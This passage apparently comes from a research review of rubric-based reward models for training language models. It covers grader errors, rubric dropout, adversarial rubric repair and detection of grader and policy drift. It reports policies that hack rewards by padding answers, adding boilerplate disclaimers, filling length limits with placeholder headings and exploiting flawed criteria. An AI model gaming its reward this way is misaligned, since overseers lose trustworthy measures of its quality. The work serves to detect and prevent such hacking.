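| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains that ice can damage burned skin | Advises against ice but gives no reason |
| Accepting a loose match in topic | 29.4% | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Mentions that the blood changes in pregnancy |

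These responses contain relevant material, unlike the near-empty ones that earned credit in the earlier audits, so a filter for empty answers would not catch them.

Missing one of two required elements accounted for 32.9% of all cases. The grader made this error even though its instructions already said to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met. The researchers didn't train a policy with split criteria, the remedy described earlier.

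The weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies produced more of the same near-misses rather than finding new ways to earn undeserved credit.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models judge every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, with instructions to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and sampled ten responses for each of 300 prompts. They then computed the probability that the policy assigns to those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

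gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, which makes a typical token about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

With the weak grader, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. With the strong grader, it kept narrowing until the end. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward. The weak grader's own reward was highest at or near the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

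Knowing when to stop training would have helped little in these runs. On a scale from 0 to 100, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

The signal depends on the policy writing well when it can see the rubric. On medical prompts, even the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, twice the best score it reached through training with the weak grader. But the gap can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out, because the target is a response that follows the rubric. In the runs with the strong grader, the gap kept improving while the ratings the panel gave without the rubric fell below those of the untrained policy.

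### Correct verdicts and worse answers

For their second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models choose between the policy trained on medicine with the strong grader and the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

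| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The other three runs showed the same pattern. Training with the strong grader instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

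The instructions for the comparison without a rubric favoured the untrained policy's shorter answers. They required the models to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer can therefore lose points even if the same share of its claims is true.

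During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at eight checkpoints. The more a response satisfied criteria for including something, the longer it tended to be (a correlation of 0.53) and the more false claims it tended to contain (0.20). The share of its claims that were false was essentially unrelated to how well it satisfied those criteria (−0.01). The responses therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

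The researchers attribute the longer answers to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on criteria for including something. Satisfaction of these criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Satisfaction rose most for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add as boilerplate, from 25.6% to 60.4%. This evidence is only correlational, because no run changed the balance between the two kinds of criteria.

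On HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, the same policy's overall rating from graders without a rubric fell by only 0.24. The more balanced rubrics can't explain this smaller fall, because the policy never trained on them and these graders didn't see them. Mahmoud and colleagues, however, consider the weaker effects consistent with that balance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also compared trained and untrained policies using judges without a rubric. In medicine, two judges preferred the untrained policy in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, the judges disagreed sharply, with one preferring the untrained policy in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

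As described earlier, that study recovered a third of the lost quality without adding criteria, by grouping the existing ones and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met. Missing criteria were therefore not the only cause of the loss. The researchers then added a failure clause to each group, which names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the reward with failure clauses by 5.8.

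Training with groups and failure clauses raised a four-billion-parameter policy's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. This recovered 38% of the drop from the untrained policy's score of 54.1. Most of the improvement could have come from the grouping alone.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* aims to reduce a policy's reliance on particular criteria without changing their wording. At each training step, the program leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to a prompt lose the same criteria, so GRPO still compares them on equal terms. The method adds no grader calls because the grader still judges the full rubric. Evaluation uses every criterion.

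Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 6 points, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth a point each. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Dropout therefore makes the reward for relying on one criterion less dependable. The researchers offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism, and the effect is the same for a response that deserves its lead on one hard criterion.

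They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the policy's answers to a separate test set. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak. Late in that run, the responses all reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

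The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Science: no dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

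Dropout rates between 30% and 50% worked best. The researchers tried 60% only on the largest medical policy, and its score fell to 27.7, below the run without dropout. At that rate, the remaining criteria may cover too little of what makes a good answer.

Dropout also reduced undeserved credit. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted between 87% and 90% of criteria for the largest policies with or without dropout. But dropping half the criteria lowered the share that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected from 41.5% to 37.9% in medicine and from 43.4% to 34.7% in science.

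Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With 50% dropout, the largest science policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak. Without dropout, that policy peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average that dropout maintained later, so stopping training near the peak would have helped more. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop. Almost every result comes from a single run, and Claude may also misjudge responses.

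Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. One science rubric, about rolling a die, has three criteria that each require the probability calculation or its result. Dropping criteria independently at a rate of 50% removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It raised Claude's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than independent dropout did, across the two fields and three policy sizes.

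The researchers also tested POW3R, Tyagi and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between responses. It averaged 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. A policy that is learning to exploit a criterion will satisfy it in some responses and not others, so POW3R may add weight to the criteria being exploited. But the version they tested didn't balance the categories or adjust the weights gradually, as the original does, so the full method might perform differently.

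### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout can't add missing criteria, but writing a bad answer that scores well can reveal them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks where the supplied evidence can't support the requested conclusion, so an honest answer has to explain why. The benchmark has 169 such tasks and 48 answerable ones as controls.

One task asks for a definitive percentage probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain results for hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. That inference is false, but the grader followed the rubric and gave 100 to another model's answer claiming 0.0% and 36 to the honest answer.

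Qin and colleagues give each task a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must and must not claim. They call a rubric exploited if a checking model finds that the attacking answer violates the certificate and the attacking answer still scores at least as high as a prepared honest one. They tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 tasks, and the attacks exploited between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Replacing the grader with either of two other models changed none of the 60 verdicts on exploitation, although only ten of those cases involved a dishonest answer.

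A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. For three rubric-writing models, exploitation on the 45 hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%, though chance could explain the first two changes. None of the 45 attacks succeeded against rubrics written directly from the certificates, but this test was not fully independent because the checking model used the same certificates to classify answers as dishonest.

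The rates also depend heavily on the checking model. On the same 45 attacks, Claude Opus 5 flagged exploitation in 33.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75.6%. Qin and colleagues had no independent human labels to determine which was right.

None of these tests trained a policy, and the attacking model could read the rubric, which a policy normally can't. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. For five tasks, it wrote no honest answer. For the other 13, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. An honest answer can therefore still get the top score under a flawed rubric when there are only a few ordinary answers to compare. Training generates far more answers, so it is more likely to find one that exploits the flaw.

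*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such attacks to repair rubrics before training. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, has one model write a response that passes every criterion but fails the task. A judge that doesn't see the rubric confirms that the defect is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric, and the program accepts the revision only if the bad response now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds that the revision kept the valid criteria. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

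The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the request ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. Writing an actual bad response was important, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. The repaired rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one set of tests, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

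The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They raised the seven-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, while directly written rubrics raised it to 30.2% and the best competing method raised it to 32.4%. On HealthBench-Hard, a medical test unlike the training requests, the same policy's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with RubricArmor's rubrics and to 29.6 with directly written ones.

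Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Gains that survive a correction for length are unlikely to come from padding alone, but unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they didn't measure whether the training reward diverged from an independent score. They also used the same model as attacker, judge and repairer, so a defect that it can't detect would remain in the rubric. The repairs end before training starts, so they can't address a weakness that only the policy exposes. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

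## Drift of the policy, the grader and the rubric

An audit before training tests one grader, with one rubric, on responses from one policy. All three can change later. Drift is any such change that makes the grader's scores mean something different from what they meant in the audit:

- Policy drift: the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the audit, and the grader misjudges them.
- Grader drift: the grader changes, usually because its provider replaces the model or a developer rewrites its prompt.
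- Rubric drift: a developer or a program edits the criteria or their weights.

### Telling them apart

Suppose the average reward in a training run rises from 0.60 to 0.70 between two checkpoints. Before training, people and the grader scored the same 200 responses with the original rubric, and both averages were 0.60. To find the cause of the rise, a developer can have the current grader score those responses again, once with the original rubric and once with the current one. The developer can also have people score a sample of the policy's new responses with the original rubric.

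| Cause of the rise | Fixed set, current grader, original rubric | Fixed set, current grader, current rubric | New responses, scored by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Policy drift | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Grader drift | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Rubric drift | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The table assumes that only one thing changed and that a new grader or rubric affects old and new responses alike. The fixed set can't be used to distinguish real improvement from policy drift, because neither affects the old responses. Distinguishing them requires a small number of new labels. If the grader's error on a single response has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 newly labelled responses would be enough to detect a gap of 0.1 four times in five.

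People who label responses about an image need to see the image. If they read only the text, as a text-only grader does, they may accept the same invented details, and their scores will rise along with the grader's.

Average scores can also be misleading. GRPO ignores a uniform shift in the scores, so such a shift distorts the reward curve without affecting training. If the grader instead raises half of the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average stays the same but training is distorted. The developer should therefore also check whether the grader still ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order.

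### When the policy changes

In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, undeserved credit grew as the policy trained against a weak grader, although the grader and rubric stayed the same. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured a related property, calibration, throughout training. For example, if a grader is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

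The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems and compared two graders built from the same 27-billion-parameter model. Both graders returned the probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. The ordinary grader used the probabilities the model assigned to the two option letters. The other grader was a version of the model trained to choose among named options. The researchers adjusted both graders' probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept the adjustments fixed.

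A program checked every training response against the answer key and recorded the result without adding it to the reward. With 256 responses per step for 100 steps, each run produced 25,600 labelled samples of the policy's own writing. The researchers sorted the samples into ten bins by predicted probability and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

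Here n_b is the number of samples in bin b, N is the total number of samples, accuracy_b is the share of correct answers in the bin, and confidence_b is the bin's average predicted probability. A bin with a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.10, which is weighted by the bin's size.

The error was 0.074 for the specially trained grader and 0.141 for the ordinary one. Throughout training, the specially trained grader's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary grader's stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below. Neither run showed the growing overestimate that reward hacking would cause, but each lasted only 100 steps.

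The difference in calibration had little effect on the policy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% before training to 76.8% with the better-calibrated grader, 75.5% with the ordinary one and 76.9% with the answer key. The 1.3-point difference between the two graders may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points and each result comes from a single run.

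One reason is that the two graders were closer on the score differences within a group, which are all that GRPO uses. When one of eight answers was correct, the better-calibrated grader gave it the top score 59.3% of the time and the ordinary one 52.3%. Another reason is that in 57% of groups the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so neither grader could provide much signal. The researchers also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny score differences between eight correct answers had little effect.

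The grader was less well calibrated when the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. It overrated the policy's answers, and its calibration error was 0.11. The grader and its instructions were the same as before, but it was receiving a different kind of answer. The researchers propose readjusting the grader's probabilities using about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They tested this on code, where it lowered the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

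A developer can also test whether an old calibration still holds before relying on it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a function that uses a grader's cheap scores to predict an expensive, trusted score. For each new policy, they collect a small sample of trusted scores and test whether the predictions are correct on average. The function passed for three policies but failed for a fourth, which had been instructed to be unhelpful and whose trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. The trusted scores came from GPT-5 rather than from people, and the study compared finished policies instead of training one.

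### When the grader changes

Developers who use a grader through a company's service may not know when the model behind it changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for companies that monitor a product with a language-model grader. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the grader has become stricter. The study concerns evaluation, but its method could also apply to training because it needs only a grader and a set of labelled responses.

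Li's method uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses that people have already scored:

1. Before monitoring starts, the grader scores every anchor, and the program records the average gap between its scores and people's.
2. During monitoring, the current grader scores a randomly chosen anchor after every few new items.
3. The program keeps running tallies of the evidence that the gap has changed, two for each quality it monitors. One tally grows if the grader becomes stricter and the other if it becomes more lenient.
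4. If a tally passes a threshold, the program reports a change in the grader.

Each tally works like a gambler's winnings. It starts at 1, and each new anchor score multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ · (baseline gap − current gap)

for the tally that tests for strictness. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier scores, and the program rescales the gaps to run from 0 to 1. If the grader hasn't changed, e averages 1, so the tally has no tendency to grow. If the grader's scores fall by 0.12, the rescaled gap falls by 0.06. With λ at 1.5, each anchor score then multiplies the tally by 1.09 on average, and without noise the tally would pass 100 after 54 anchor scores.

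With five qualities, the program keeps ten tallies and uses 100 as the threshold. An unchanged grader then has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary statistical test lacks this guarantee when it is repeated after every new score. In Li's experiments, such a test gave false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

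The anchors can detect only a change in the grader, since changes to the product don't affect them. But a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores, which can set off the product's alarm first. Li therefore blames the grader if the grader's alarm comes before the product's alarm or within a set number of items after it.

Li tested the method on human-rated assistant responses and summaries, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every five items. The first test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score for most qualities by 0.02 to 0.07. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant responses, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With only 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in four of 60 streams on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the product, partly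 because the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. Li ran 120 streams on each dataset, half of which also had a decline in the product. When the grader's alarm was allowed to come up to 300 items after the product's alarm, the method correctly identified the change in the grader in 110 streams of assistant responses and all 120 streams of summaries. With a limit of 50 items, it did so in 91 streams of responses and 115 of summaries.

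A training run could use anchors more simply by scoring all 200 at every checkpoint. This would take fewer gradings than a single step of many runs, though the developer would still need to allow for repeated testing. The developer would also need to check individual scores, not only average gaps. After the change of model, the new grader scored between 17% and 37% of assistant responses differently from the old one, depending on the quality, even though no average moved by more than 0.072. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between gradings, but any that change the order of responses to the same prompt would affect GRPO, even if the average stayed the same.

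### Recalibrating the grader

When a grader stops agreeing with people, a developer can change it by revising its prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested this for graders of customer-service conversations. They use "judge drift" to mean that a fixed grader agrees less with people because the conversations change, which corresponds to policy drift in this report. Like Li, they studied evaluation and didn't train a policy.

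Each test stream had 500 conversation turns with human ratings from 1 to 5. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings. At six scheduled points, a program used recent ratings to rewrite the grader's scoring instructions, add examples, or do both. The researchers tested six such programs with each of two graders.

In one case, on streams that all had the same kind of change, the grader's typical error before the change was 54.3% lower with the revised prompt than with the original. Right after the change, it was 8.4% higher. It was still 3.9% higher after the next revision, but 31.8% lower after the last one. The revised prompt had probably become too specialized for the earlier conversations, though Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

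Across all the streams, the twelve combinations of program and grader ended with smaller errors than the original prompt gave, but ten of them didn't regain their earlier advantage. In the best settings, revising the prompt whenever recent errors were high worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule, lowering the error from 0.53 to 0.47 points for one program and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another. All these results depend on getting an accurate human rating immediately after every turn, which would rarely be possible in a training run.

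### Rewriting criteria during training

In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that rubric edits can preserve a grader's agreement with people on a benchmark but shift its preferences on other data. That shift can also change the behaviour of a policy trained on the grader's verdicts.

Some developers nevertheless deliberately change rubrics during training, because fewer of a fixed rubric's criteria separate the responses as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026) tracked when all eight responses to a prompt first received full credit on each original criterion, and found that criteria kept reaching this point throughout training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, gives the further reason that fixed criteria can't take account of new evidence the policy finds.

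*RARE* tested one rubric revision in isolation. It started two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the original rubric and one with the revised rubric, and kept both rubrics fixed. GPT-5.4 then scored both policies by a separate, unchanging standard. The policy trained with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20. Because the runs shared a starting point and data order, the rubric is the likely cause of the difference.

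*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the rubric at every training step. The current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and an earlier version of the policy writes eight more. A language model compares them in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns these into weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria join the human-written ones for that step.

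In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards only the statement that limewater turns milky. Two responses say this, but one adds an irrelevant fact about acid. The original rubric gives them the same score, but comparing the responses can reveal the difference and lead to a new criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail.

They also prove that missing criteria cause an error in the policy's update that is at most proportional to the total weight of those criteria. Adding a criterion lowers this limit only if it belongs to the true standard, and the procedure does not guarantee that it does.

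The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three rows come from training on general requests, and the last two from training on science and mathematics questions.

| Test | Untrained | Human-written rubrics | With criteria added during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
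| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

The added criteria improved every score, but adjusting for length reduced the gain on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. Comparing responses was important, since the unadjusted win rate was only 48.1 when the language model wrote new criteria from single responses.

These tasks involved only text. For captions, the same procedure could cause a new kind of error. Rezaei and colleagues instruct the language model to base every new criterion on one of the responses and not on its own knowledge. If one caption mentions a dog and the other doesn't, a model that can't see the photograph might add the criterion "mentions the dog". If there is no dog in the photograph, the grader would then reward captions for mentioning one for the rest of that step.

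### Training the grader

A developer can also train the model that writes the criteria or the one that applies them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train both in a system called Rubric-ARM. The training data are pairs of responses with a known preference. One model writes a rubric, the other uses it to choose a response, and both are rewarded when that choice matches the known preference. The researchers train one model at a time so that neither has to learn while the other is changing.

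Accuracy on preference tests averaged 74.8% when training started with the judge and 72.4% when it started with the rubric writer. Both models finish training before they grade a policy, so the grading standard stays fixed while the policy trains. A policy trained with GRPO and Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4 over several benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for one trained with another learned judge and 46.8 before training.

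DynamicRubric, from *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), changes its grading criteria as the policy trains. A rubric writer is given the policy's responses to a prompt and writes yes/no criteria for that set of responses. A second model, which stays fixed throughout, applies the criteria. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the policy.

The rubric writer earns part of its reward for criteria that separate the responses. If a share v of the responses meets a criterion, the criterion earns v(1 − v), weighted by its importance. Before weighting, v(1 − v) is 0.25 when four of eight responses pass, about 0.11 when seven pass, and zero when all pass. But a criterion that passes the four worst responses earns as much as one that passes the four best. The program therefore also applies the criteria to seven other responses to the same prompt, whose ranking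 is known, and rewards the writer for reproducing that ranking.

On preference tests, the rubric writer averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the known rankings and 52.7% without the reward for separation. The rankings helped only slightly, but they may matter more over many rounds of training if useless criteria build up, which this comparison didn't test.

An eight-billion-parameter policy trained with DynamicRubric won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The same policy won 58.5% when trained with rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote from the prompt alone. However, the rubric writers differed both in whether they saw the responses and in whether they were trained for the task.

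A second round of training is a better test of whether the rubrics should change as the policy improves. The researchers continued training the improved policy, once with the rubric writer from the first round and once with a version updated on the policy's new responses. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four writing and general-request benchmarks. Language models judge these benchmarks, but the trained policies also improved on mathematics and coding tests, where scores depend less on a judge's preferences.

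### Comparing rewards from different steps

The main objection to a changing standard is that rewards from different steps no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a response meets four of five equally weighted criteria and scores 0.80. Later, the program adds three criteria aimed at the policy's remaining faults. A better response now meets all five original criteria and one new one, but scores only 6/8, or 0.75. *EvoRubrics* (2026) makes such changes within every training step to make the rubric more demanding as the policy improves.

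GRPO can tolerate criteria that change between steps because it compares only responses graded by the same criteria. Methods that carry over an expected score from earlier steps, such as those using the second network that GRPO dropped, would have to keep relearning that score. For GRPO, the changes are a problem mainly when a developer uses the reward curve to choose a checkpoint, decide when to stop or look for reward hacking. If the criteria also change back and forth, the policy may unlearn in one step what an earlier step rewarded.

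*EvoRS* (2026) argues that the reward must nevertheless keep changing, since each update changes the responses it scores. The two positions are compatible if the developer keeps a separate standard for measuring progress. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on held-out prompts using only the human-written criteria. On general requests, the policy trained with added criteria scored 63.2, compared with 61.0 without them, so it also did better by the original standard. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different system from EvoRubrics, builds part of such a standard into the reward by keeping a base rubric and the grader fixed while other criteria change. Logging the base rubric's score separately would let the developer compare progress across training steps, but that score would miss any improvement that only the new criteria measure.
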